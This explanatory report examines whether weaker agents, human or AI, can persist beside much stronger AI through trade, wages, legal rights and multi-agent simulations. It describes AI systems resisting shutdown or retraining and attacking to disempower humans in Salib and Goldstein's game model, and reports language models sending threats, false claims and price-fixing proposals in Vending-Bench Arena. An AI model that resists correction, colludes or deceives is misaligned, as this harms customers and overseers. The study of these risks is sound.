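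## Trading with a much stronger partner

Olson's ruler leaves his villagers half their grain because he lives off their work. He could still have a use for them even if he could do every job better than they could. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, as long as its lead is larger in some tasks than in others. Economists call this comparative advantage.

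Suppose a stronger agent can make 10 reports or 10 meals in a day, and a weaker one can make 1 report or 4 meals. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the stronger agent could have written a whole report, but the weaker one could have written only a quarter of a report. What an agent gives up in this way is its opportunity cost. A meal has a lower opportunity cost for the weaker agent, even though it cooks more slowly, so both gain if it sells meals at any price between a quarter of a report and a whole one. If each wants 2 meals a day and a meal costs half a report, they end the day with the following:

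| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 8 reports, 2 meals | 0.5 reports, 2 meals | 8.5 reports, 4 meals |
| With trade | 9 reports, 2 meals | 1 report, 2 meals | 10 reports, 4 meals |

By trading, the two agents produce 1.5 more reports without working any longer, so the exchange is not constant-sum. The stronger agent gets two thirds of the gain, but the weaker one doubles its reports.

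Trade can still benefit both agents when the gap is much wider, but the stronger one has less reason to bother. If it could make 1,000 reports or 1,000 meals a day, buying 2 meals would still save it 1 report, but that is only a thousandth of its daily output. If ordering and checking the food took more than a thousandth of its day, it would be better off cooking for itself.

### What comparative advantage does not promise

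In this example only time is scarce, but meals also need land. Suppose the weaker agent rents the field that supplies its 4 meals, and the stronger agent could grow enough for 10 meals there. If the stronger agent can copy itself, and running a copy for a day uses resources worth 1 meal, it can offer the landlord up to 9 meals in rent. The weaker agent can offer at most 4, which would leave it nothing to eat.

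Without the field, the weaker agent can still write 1 report a day and sell it. But the stronger agent could write that report itself in the time it takes to make a meal, so it will give less than 1 meal for the report. If the weaker agent needs 3 meals a day to live, it starves, even though both sides gain from every sale. Ricardo's argument shows that trade leaves each side better off than it would be without trade, but not that either side earns enough to live on.

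If the weaker agent owns the field, it can charge up to 9 meals in rent and eat better than it did by working. But the stronger agent may then prefer to seize the field. It gains 1 report a day by buying meals. Owning the field would give it 9 meals a day after subtracting what the copy uses, worth 4.5 reports at the original exchange rate of half a report per meal. Seizing the field leaves it better off unless using force takes the equivalent of more than 3.5 reports a day or it has some other reason to hold back.

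### Horses and tractors

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that computers would do to human workers what tractors had done to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still pull as well as before, but they ate the crops from roughly a quarter of the country's harvested land, and farmers who bought tractors could sell those crops instead. A horse might still have had a comparative advantage in some kinds of pulling, but that work was worth less than the horse's feed.

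The analogy fails in an important way because horses owned nothing and their owners decided how many foals to breed. Horses could not buy shares in a tractor company, learn another trade or vote for a tax on tractors. People can, so a machine that replaces someone's labour may still make that person richer. The analogy fits better for people who have only their labour to sell and little political influence.

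Machines have been replacing human labour for two centuries while wages have risen enormously, but people still did many tasks better than those machines. Economists disagree about what would happen if people no longer did any task better.

### Scarce computing power

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could have well-paid work even then, because computing power (compute) is limited. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the principle in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) with a tax lawyer called Alice. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

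Unlike Alice, an AI system can get more hours of work by copying itself, but each copy needs processors and electricity. Suppose the processors that could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work could earn $500 in that time by designing drugs. Their owner would give up that $500 by using them for bookkeeping, so the owner would have no reason to replace a bookkeeper who charged less than $500 an hour. The economics website Econlib makes the same argument, with time as the limit for humans and compute as the limit for AI.

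When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had only said it was possible for everyone to have a good job. Many readers had taken this as a promise. He also accepts that people could be in trouble if AI systems outbid them for land and electricity, as the stronger agent did for the field.

A critical reply, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in such unfamiliar conditions. One assumption that may fail is that the supply of compute is fixed. If processors cost $20 an hour to build and run but earn $500, companies will build more of them and put them to less and less valuable work, until the last one earns little more than $20 and the bookkeeper can't charge much more than that. New uses for compute could keep its value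 high for a while, depending on whether people find valuable uses faster than they build processors.

### A ceiling on wages

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models the long-run effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it assumes can do all economically valuable work given enough compute. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages converge to the value of the compute needed to do the same work. For example, if $3 worth of compute can do an hour of bookkeeping, an employer has no reason to pay a person $4 for it.

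Output eventually becomes a simple sum of what compute and people contribute. In simplified form,

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the compute in use, H is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from each unit of compute. If H stays at 10 units while Q grows, labour's share of income shrinks:

| Compute in use (Q) | Human work, measured in compute (H) | Labour's share of income |
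|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 99,990 | 10 | 0.01% |

Workers earn as much in the last row as in the first, so a vanishing share need not mean poverty. But in the last row, output would fall by only 0.01% if they all stopped working. Olson's villagers had some protection because their ruler would lose his revenue without them, but these workers would have almost none.

Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's more hopeful suggestion that the economy may never automate much of today's work, because compute will go to bottlenecks such as reducing existential risks. People would then earn a living from work that AI systems don't do, much as wild dogs live partly on duikers, which lions seldom hunt.

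In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of an argument about ants. A superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above ants, but it would still have opportunity costs, so it might gain from trading with them. People don't trade with ants, though, partly because they can't explain what they want. AI systems can talk to people, but dealing with a very slow partner may still take more effort than the trade is worth.

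Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) respond to Restrepo in *Discussion*. They praise him for defining AGI in economic terms and call his predictions striking. But those predictions describe a world that already has abundant compute, and wages could behave quite differently before compute becomes abundant.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. Human work consists of tasks of varying complexity, and machines learn to do ever more complex ones. Automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into the tasks that remain, while investment in equipment pushes wages up by making that work more productive. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. They can also fall well before that point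 if automation outpaces investment, and a shortage of something that can't be produced, such as land, can make the fall worse.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four of these scenarios, which range from steady growth of about 2 per cent a year to full automation within 5 years. Each scenario starts from an assumed speed of automation, so we cannot use them to judge which outcome is likely.

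### Why ownership matters more than skill

Suppose a surgeon earns $400,000 a year until $10,000 worth of compute can do the same work. The surgeon can then earn no more than $10,000 a year from surgery. Retraining may not help much, because the cost of compute also limits what the surgeon could earn in other work. But someone who owns a millionth of the economy's compute receives about a millionth of the income from it, and that income grows as the economy adds more compute. Income that no longer goes to workers must go to the owners of compute, land and other capital.

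In these models, humans could grow rich beside AI systems that surpass them at everything, if humans own those systems or the resources the systems need. But many people own very little, and an average that includes the owners of data centres would not show how those people live. Owning property also helps only as far as institutions protect it. The Cherokee, for example, lost their land even though they owned farms and had a Supreme Court ruling in their favour.

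### What has happened to jobs so far

The employment data show no general collapse in demand for human work, but some signs of trouble for some young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, total employment at the firms covered rose by about 6 per cent, while employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 per cent.

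By contrast, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss many more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the work, while employment was flat or rising in those where it mostly helps people work.

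Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll data. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

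The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work, rather than AI, has reduced junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), he points out that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. The same article cites a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. But the gap in the payroll data persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for remote work, and it was still widening in 2026.

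Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect on the graduates of 2026. They used a monthly government survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, gives the rate as 7.3 per cent, which was higher than the previous summer but within the normal range. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly 2 percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

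Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager lowers employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that the number of young workers and workers without degrees fell in more exposed occupations, while the number of graduates rose. But the unemployment rate of graduates from those occupations also rose by 0.55 percentage points, which suggests that more of them were losing jobs even as others found them.

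These results concern AI systems that still leave people plenty to do. We can learn something from them about who loses first when AI takes over some tasks, but very little about what wages would be if AI could take over every task.

### Legal rights as a way to make trade pay

Salib and Goldstein ask how humans and AI systems with different goals could come to prefer trade to conflict. They consider moderately powerful systems, which humans cannot reliably control but which could not reliably defeat humanity. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system pursues the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, which gives the system a reason to resist. If it does, governments are likely to side with the company.

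In their model, each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or it can ignore the other and pursue its own goals. They choose these payoffs for illustration:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

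A law against arbitrarily shutting down AI systems would not reliably solve the problem. Salib and Goldstein argue that this protection would help AI systems about as much as it would hurt humans, and that humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it. A contract not to attack would be no better, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make much smaller agreements, such as a vaccine design in exchange for some compute. For this, the systems would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. In the model, every completed exchange gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. For example, Indian cities with a history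 of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today.

Contract rights make peace possible in this model, but they do not guarantee it. If one side expects the other to attack, it does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 points instead of 0. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium, and each side needs some reason to trust that the other will choose trade.

The calculation also treats a point in the distant future as worth as much as a point today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000 points, which is less than attacking would gain. The discount has to be less than 0.06 per cent per exchange for trade to be worth more. That may be realistic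 if the two sides trade thousands of times a day, but not if either fears that the other will soon attack it.

A more serious problem is that the victor gets a single fixed prize while the traders keep earning, even though a victor could also go on using what it had seized. In the earlier example, the field would yield 9 meals a day for as long as the stronger agent held it, while trade gained the agent only 1 report a day. Whether trade beats conquest depends on how much the weaker side adds compared with what the stronger side could do with the weaker side's resources.

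AI systems might use their new rights to gather power until they no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, because a system with property has something to lose, so the law can deter it with penalties. But deterrence works only while courts and governments can still impose those penalties.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing left to offer. AI systems might buy resources from people for a while, but once they had bought what they wanted, only human labour could keep the trade going. Salib and Goldstein expect that labour to stay valuable for longer than many people think, though they concede that very powerful systems may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. In a footnote, they suggest that humans could prolong the peace with a device that would destroy resources valuable to AI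 systems after a takeover. This would make conquest less profitable without giving AI systems a reason to buy human labour.

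## What learning agents do in artificial worlds

Researchers can build small simulated worlds in which computer programs compete for food, space or money, then change one rule and start the world again. These simulations are useful because nobody can yet observe an economy in which AI systems do every job better than people, and historians cannot rerun the last thousand years with the Amazon frontier closed.

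An artificial world can test whether weaker agents persist only if its agents differ in strength and those that get too few resources disappear. If all agents are equally strong, the experiment can show that competitors spread out, but not that the strong leave room for the weak. If no agent can disappear, the weak survive because the rules guarantee it.

### Programs that copy themselves

Avida, a system developed in the 1990s, fills a computer's memory with digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors. Each new copy overwrites an existing organism, so the organisms compete for space. An organism that performs certain logical operations on numbers gets extra processor time and copies itself faster.

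If these rewards never run out, the lineage that earns the most tends to take over. In *Evolution of Stable Ecosystems in Populations of Digital Organisms* (2002), Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria instead tied the rewards to resources that the organisms use up. With several such resources, the population split into coexisting types that obtained their rewards in different ways.

Chow and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, then varied how fast a mixture of resources flowed in, while keeping population size fixed. The most types evolved when the supply was intermediate. When every resource is scarce, an organism gains almost nothing by using any of them, and the fastest copier wins. When resources are plentiful, one type can use them all without exhausting them. At intermediate levels, each resource is worth having but runs short when many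 organisms use it, so a rare type that uses a neglected resource has an advantage.

This world had no separate regions or seasons, so the resources alone were enough to sustain several types. Losing types could also die out. But each surviving type was good at something, and Chow and colleagues did not test how large a handicap a type could bear if it were worse at everything.

### Spreading out to avoid a crowd

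Later researchers replaced self-copying programs with neural networks that learn by reinforcement, meaning trial and error guided by rewards. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) modelled the world of *Neural MMO* on massively multiplayer online games, in which many players share one map. An agent earns 1 point for each time step it survives. It starts with 32 units each of food and water and uses one of each per step. When either runs out, the agent begins to lose health and soon dies.

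Water is unlimited, but food grows only on forest tiles. An agent that steps on one gets 5 units of food. The tile then has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back at each step, so regrowth takes 40 steps on average. A tile can therefore supply at most about an eighth of a unit per step, and an agent that lives by foraging needs at least eight tiles to itself. In some experiments agents could also attack each other, and each point of damage moved a unit of food and a unit of water from the victim to the attacker.

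Suarez and colleagues trained one, two, four or eight populations, with up to 16 agents alive at a time in each. All members of a population used the same network and so followed the same strategy. On a fixed map, agents explored more ground when there were more of them, and populations tended to settle in different regions when there were more populations. The researchers' explanation is that agents can't outcompete others with the same network, so they look for an area with enough food for their whole population.

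The evidence for these niches is a set of coloured maps showing where each population went, with no measure of how much they overlapped. No population was designed to have worse abilities. The separation also depended on encounters being unattractive, and the maps became noisier when agents had some incentive to fight.

In one part of the study, Suarez and colleagues pitted stronger agents against weaker ones by merging populations from different experiments. Agents trained in larger, more crowded worlds outlived those trained in smaller ones. But the game keeps adding new agents from all populations equally, so even a population that always lost would get as many newcomers as the others.

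*Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the game, with rules that could protect weaker agents. Agents become better fighters with practice, but on one new map they can attack only others close to their own level. A small area around the starting point is safe but has little or no food. Farther out, food is more plentiful, but more powerful agents can attack. Wild dogs face much the same choice between poor woodland and riverbanks full of prey and lions. The experiments did not test these protections, because they used a different map where the only special protection was a ban on attacking agents that had just arrived.

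### Clams and shrubs

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which success leads to crowding. The method is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. It runs many copies of a small world, called islands. If a species earns more on one island than on others, more of its members start there in the next round.

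In the Clamity game, each agent is a clam larva that can swim until it chooses to settle, and then it can never move. A settled clam grows a shell and feeds in proportion to its size, but clams whose shells touch get nothing. Rich patches of food lie more than ten steps from the starting point.

A clam that learns alone settles immediately because it gets no food while swimming, so it never discovers the patches of rich food. With an extra reward for curiosity, it finds them only occasionally. In a crowd, clams that settle near the start block one another, so they learn to swim a little farther, and eventually some reach the patches. When Leibo and colleagues tested the trained species alone, its members still swam to the patches, even though they had nobody to avoid.

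Crowding had driven these clams to a frontier that was better than the place they left. This result is more hopeful than the wild dogs' retreat into poor woodland, but in Clamity no clam is stronger than another. When two shells touch, both clams stop feeding and neither can push the other away, so a later arrival can't force a clam off a rich patch. No species can die out either, because Leibo and colleagues keep the number of individuals in each species constant and only change how they are spread over the islands.

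In the other game, Allelopathy, agents eat two kinds of shrub, and each kind suppresses the growth of the other nearby. The longer an agent sticks to one kind, the more it earns per shrub, but its reward drops back to the minimum when it switches. Specialists in different shrubs help each other, because eating one kind makes room for the other.

In one version, the common shrub is worth at most 8 points to an agent practised at eating it, and the rare one as much as 250. Agents that live on the common shrub earn much less, but both kinds of specialist do better when the other is around, so the richer ones have a reason to want the poorer ones nearby, much as in trade. Populations of four species earned more than populations of a single species, whose members all had to learn both jobs with one network. But the poorer agents earn less because of what they eat, not because they are less able,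 so the game does not show what happens when a more capable agent wants both shrubs.

### Learners that divide the work

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* has eight learners compete at forecasting instead of for food. They predict things like the weather, taxi trips or cryptocurrency prices. Conditions switch between several regimes, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather. In each round, each learner chooses one of five forecasting methods, and only the learner with the best result updates its beliefs about the methods. The algorithm also tracks where each learner tends to win by raising the winner's affinity for the current regime.

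A specialisation index runs from 0, when a learner's affinity is spread evenly over all regimes, to 1, when it is concentrated on one. After 500 rounds, the index averaged 0.75 when learners got a bonus in their favourite regime, 0.33 when they did not, and 0.13 when they chose methods at random.

Yuhao Li, who wrote the paper, concludes that competition alone is enough to produce specialists. The difference between 0.33 and 0.13 partly supports this, but part of the result follows from the rule that only the winner learns. A learner that wins early in rainy weather gains experience that the others do not, which makes it more likely to win the next time it rains. Li expects specialisation to weaken if several of the best learners can update each round.

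Li also offers a proof that two learners with the same specialty cannot both be doing as well as possible when there are more learners than regimes. However, when a learner moves to a new regime, the proof mistakenly subtracts a competitor there instead of adding one. Suppose eight learners divide four equally valuable regimes, with two in each. A learner that moved would have to share with two others instead of one, so none has a reason to move. Learners with the same specialty can therefore persist together in this world. They differ from Gause's two *Paramecium* species in that a learner that wins less than the others doesn't starve.

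*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, by Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023), builds exclusion explicitly into the learning rule. They train several strategies inside a single agent, and when one earns a reward, they train the others to predict no reward from the same behaviour.

### Guarded orchards and home ground

Agents can also learn to keep others out. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat and colleagues, 2017), twelve agents gather apples. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and not at all where none are left. Each agent can fire a beam that removes another from the game for 25 steps.

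The agents first learned to gather so quickly that they stripped the orchard bare. Later they learned to use the beam, which kept some of them out of the game long enough for the apples to recover. When walls left only one way into a patch, some agents learned to guard the entrance and harvest the apples inside, and incomes became more unequal. This fits the reasoning about when animals guard food, since a patch with a single entrance is easy to defend.

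All the agents had the same abilities, and their incomes differed because some learned to hold the entrance. An agent left outside earned less but could not starve, so the experiment is better evidence that equally able agents can form a hierarchy than that those at the bottom can survive in it.

Knowing the terrain might help a weaker agent hold its territory. Parker, O'Connor and Asaro (2026), in *Niching Agents in The Core*, tested this with spaceships in the combat game Xpilot. They divided a map into four quadrants and put 30 ships in each. A string of binary digits controlled how each ship turned, accelerated and shot in different situations. When one ship shot down another, the victim returned after a short delay with a mixture of its own string and the victor's. A ship had to survive for 3 seconds before it could pass on its string in this way.

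After 72 hours of evolution, Parker and colleagues took 16 ships from each quadrant and matched them against 16 visiting ships from another quadrant. They ran each match ten times, for 12 hours each time, and counted the kills.

| Where they fought | Visitors came from | More kills |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrant 1: large obstacles | Quadrant 4 | Natives |
| Quadrant 2: large obstacles, more crowded | Quadrant 1 | Visitors |
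| Quadrant 3: open, with small obstacles | Quadrant 2 | Natives |
| Quadrant 4: slightly larger obstacles, more crowded | Quadrant 3 | Visitors |

Ships from the two more open quadrants won both in their own quadrants and in their opponents'. Parker and colleagues suggest that these ships could evolve to concentrate on fighting because they had fewer walls to avoid. Adapting to crowded terrain did not protect the ships there, because the terrain did not stop better fighters from entering. On the upper shore, by contrast, the weaker barnacle is safe because heat kills its competitor.

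Counting kills favours aggressive ships, however. A visitor that often crashed into walls could still win by this measure, and a native that survived by hiding would score badly. Ships also returned after every death, so neither side could lose the quadrant for good. The evolution apparently ran only once, so the fighters from quadrants 1 and 3 may owe part of their success to luck.

### Language models that share a limited resource

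Recent experiments use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven very small models compete for a resource that can serve between one and six agents at a time, much as electric cars compete for a few charging points. In each round, each model receives the number of agents that tried to use the resource in recent rounds and predicts how many will try next. A separate program turns that prediction into the probability that the agent will try. If the resource can serve every agent that tries, those agents each gain a point and the others each lose one. If too many try, the gains and losses are reversed.

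Johnson compared populations of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, every agent tried to use the resource with a fixed probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. In the most elaborate, different models learned how far to follow their own predictions and formed groups with similar agents. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least often. With more capacity, the elaborate populations hardly ever overloaded it.

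The simple agents had the right rate of use built in, although the paper's title makes the result sound like a warning about intelligence in general. All the models were also tiny by current standards, but Johnson mentions a study by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than smaller ones in the same game.

Some individuals did very well while the group failed. When the resource could serve only one agent, the elaborate population overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet agents that followed their own predictions won 84 per cent of the time. They won mostly by staying away from the resource, not by taking it from weaker agents. In an overloaded round, the points go to agents that stayed away, and at most 8.5 per cent of rounds were not overloaded, so these agents must have won by staying away in at least three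 quarters of all rounds. No agent needed the resource to survive, so we cannot infer from the win rates which agents would have survived if they had.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and leave resources unused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had language models choose between two simulated servers. One server had recovered from a failure, but its status report still listed it as unavailable. Agents missed fewer deadlines when the researchers told them that recovery was possible. But even after agents shared evidence of the recovery, groups of all five models tested left some capacity unused. A frontier relieves competition only if agents spread into it, and they don't always do so even after learning that it exists.

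Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, examined both congestion and exclusion. Several agents with computing jobs to finish competed for a small number of cheap hours on graphics processors. They could pay a fee to guarantee a place in the queue. Two agents sometimes moved each other's jobs forward and delayed everyone else's without explicitly agreeing to. The others then had to use slower or more expensive service, and some jobs could remain unfinished.

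Telling the agents to behave fairly was often not enough when the rules still made it profitable to jump the queue. The agents that lost out may have been as capable as the pair that favoured each other, since two agents can shut out a third of equal ability. An agent's place in an alliance may therefore matter more than its strength. Huang and colleagues varied the fee to see how it affected monopolisation, so their study is more about the rules of access than about unequal agents.

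### Strong and weak models in the same market

Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Bench*, did put models of very different ability into one economy. Each of 20 language models ran a shop with starting funds of 22,500. In each of six rounds, the shops bid for a limited stock of goods, set their prices and wrote a slogan. Simulated buyers noticed shops whose slogans suited them and bought from the cheapest of those. Zheng and colleagues repeated the whole contest ten times. These are some of the average profits:

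| Model | Profit |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36,589 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26,104 |
| o3 | 13,368 |
| GPT-4o | 7,619 |
| Phi-4 | 7,565 |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 1,360 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 616 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0 |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | −58 |

The two Gemini models made slightly more than half of the 20 shops' total profit. Model size, measured in parameters, predicted profit poorly. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, earned more than five times as much as an ERNIE model with 300 billion. The lower-earning models' slogans suited buyers about as well as the leaders' did, so they probably earned less mainly because of their bidding and pricing.

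No model came close to ruin on average, but keeping a shop open evidently cost nothing, so a model could be shut out of the market completely and still count as a survivor. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, never managed to submit a valid bid and finished with a profit of exactly zero. People and animals couldn't survive that way because they have to eat even when they earn nothing. All 20 models competed in every run, so we can't tell how much more the weaker ones would have earned without the Gemini models.

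*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which language models, usually four, each run a vending machine at the same location for a year. They serve the same customers and can email one another. Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, and the simulation removes any agent that fails to pay for ten days in a row. An agent that sold nothing and had no other expenses would run out of money after 250 days and be removed before the year ended.

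Li and colleagues studied 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulated years, which involved 13 models. They classified 12.6 per cent as misaligned because they contained a threat, manipulation, a false claim or an attempt to fix prices. Most of these contained false claims. Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email when they had just received one or were short of stock. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 emailed Gemini 3 Pro to suggest that they charge the same prices for snacks and water, which would have helped the sellers at the customers' expense.

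Li and colleagues found no evidence that more capable models were especially likely to exploit weaker ones. That is reassuring about fraud and threats, but it does not show that the weaker models were safe. A stronger seller could still ruin a weaker one by cutting prices, which Li and colleagues deliberately count as ordinary competition, not exploitation.

### When the larger models run out first

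Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, measured survival directly and found that the larger models shut down first. Five language models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, use energy whenever they generate tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Each day they can earn 200 units of energy by correctly answering an easy question, 500 for a medium one and 800 for a hard one. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they share the reward. An agent with no energy left shuts down and can return only if another agent donates some.

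The energy an agent uses is

cost = 0.015 × tokens × √size

where size is in billions of parameters. A model with 9 billion therefore pays 1.5 times as much per token as one with 4 billion. Hansen and colleagues ran each version five times for up to 30 days. In the competitive version, they told each agent to maximise its own energy, and in the cooperative version the energy of the whole group. The table gives the average number of days each model was active:

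| Model and size | Competitive | Competitive, half as many jobs | Competitive, no charge for size | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (4) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (4) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (8) | 14.0 | 9.2 | 30 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9) | 5.2 | 7.2 | 30 | 10.4 |

No agents shut down without the extra charge, but removing it also reduced the energy charged per token for every model, to half the earlier amount for the smallest models and a third for the largest. The result therefore doesn't show whether the larger models shut down because of the extra charge. If every model had been charged the smallest models' original rate, and the agents had behaved the same way, the two larger models would have earned only about 0.87 and 0.76 units of energy for each unit they spent. The three smaller ones would still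 have earned more than they spent. The larger models probably would have run out of energy eventually even at equal rates, because they used so many more tokens.

Without the charge for size, the larger models earned roughly 200 and 230 units a day in the competitive version, while the smaller ones earned between about 120 and 200. The larger models resemble the fast-growing species in Tilman's theory, which gains more when food is plentiful but needs more to survive. A weaker agent that can live on less may therefore outlast a stronger one when energy is expensive.

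In Tilman's theory, though, the frugal species wins by using up the food its competitor needs, whereas the small language models didn't deprive the larger ones of jobs. Twelve new jobs appeared each day for at most five agents, and even the version with six jobs a day had enough for every agent. The larger models ran down their own reserves, and the smaller ones would probably have survived with or without them. Agents also rarely tried to hurt each other. When Hansen and colleagues let them spend 10 units to make a job worthless, only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in all.

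The smaller models were in more danger when they cooperated. They gave energy to revive the larger ones, which soon used it up. Gemma4-E4B used 29 per cent of its actions to donate. It shut down at least once in two of the five runs, but never in the ordinary competitive version.

The Energy Society and Vending-Bench Arena are the only worlds here in which learning agents or language models of unequal ability can run out of what they need and disappear. Neural MMO, Clamity and the forecasting contest mainly show that agents of equal ability spread out or divide the work. The Energy Society comes closest to testing which agents persist, but it leaves out the pressure that a stronger competitor puts on a weaker one. Researchers could measure that pressure with an experiment like Connell's on barnacles, running the same small models with and without the larger ones when there are too few jobs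 for all of them.

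## Whether the stronger fill the open ground

The Energy Society had more jobs than agents. If models with spare energy could have copied themselves, the copies would have needed jobs, and the surplus of jobs would soon have disappeared. A frontier relieves competition for longer when agents fill it slowly.

### How quickly growth fills a frontier

Suppose an agent's holdings grow by a fixed proportion g each year, and the frontier is N times as large as what it holds now. It will fill the frontier in

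years = ln N / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Size of the frontier, relative to present holdings | Growth of 3% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 234 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 times | 312 years | 13 years |
| 1 million times | 467 years | 20 years |
| 1 billion times | 701 years | 30 years |

A frontier ten times larger lasts only 78 years longer if the agent's holdings grow at 3 per cent a year, and a little over 3 years longer if they double annually. The frontier also fills with little warning. At 3 per cent growth, the agent holds only 2 per cent of the smallest frontier after a century and half of it after 210 years, then takes the other half in about 23 more years.

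A weaker agent can do well while the frontier is open. If two agents start with 1 unit each beside a frontier of 1,000 units, and one grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 2, they fill the frontier after about 230 years. The faster one then has roughly 906 units and the slower one 96. The slower agent's share has fallen from half to about a tenth, but it has almost a hundred times what it started with. It becomes vulnerable when the frontier closes, because the faster agent can then expand only by using its own holdings better or by taking what the slower one has.

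Explorers travelling outwards through space keep reaching new ground, but not fast enough to keep up with exponential growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so the region that ships can reach is at best a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time and whose volume grows with the cube of time. After t years, the volume is growing at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 30 per cent in year 10, 3 per cent in year 100 and 0.3 per cent in year 1,000. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year grows faster than the reachable volume from about year 100. If it held a thousandth of that volume at that point, it would fill the whole volume in about 400 years, compared with 234 if the frontier had stopped expanding. For an economy that doubles every year, the frontier's expansion makes almost no difference.

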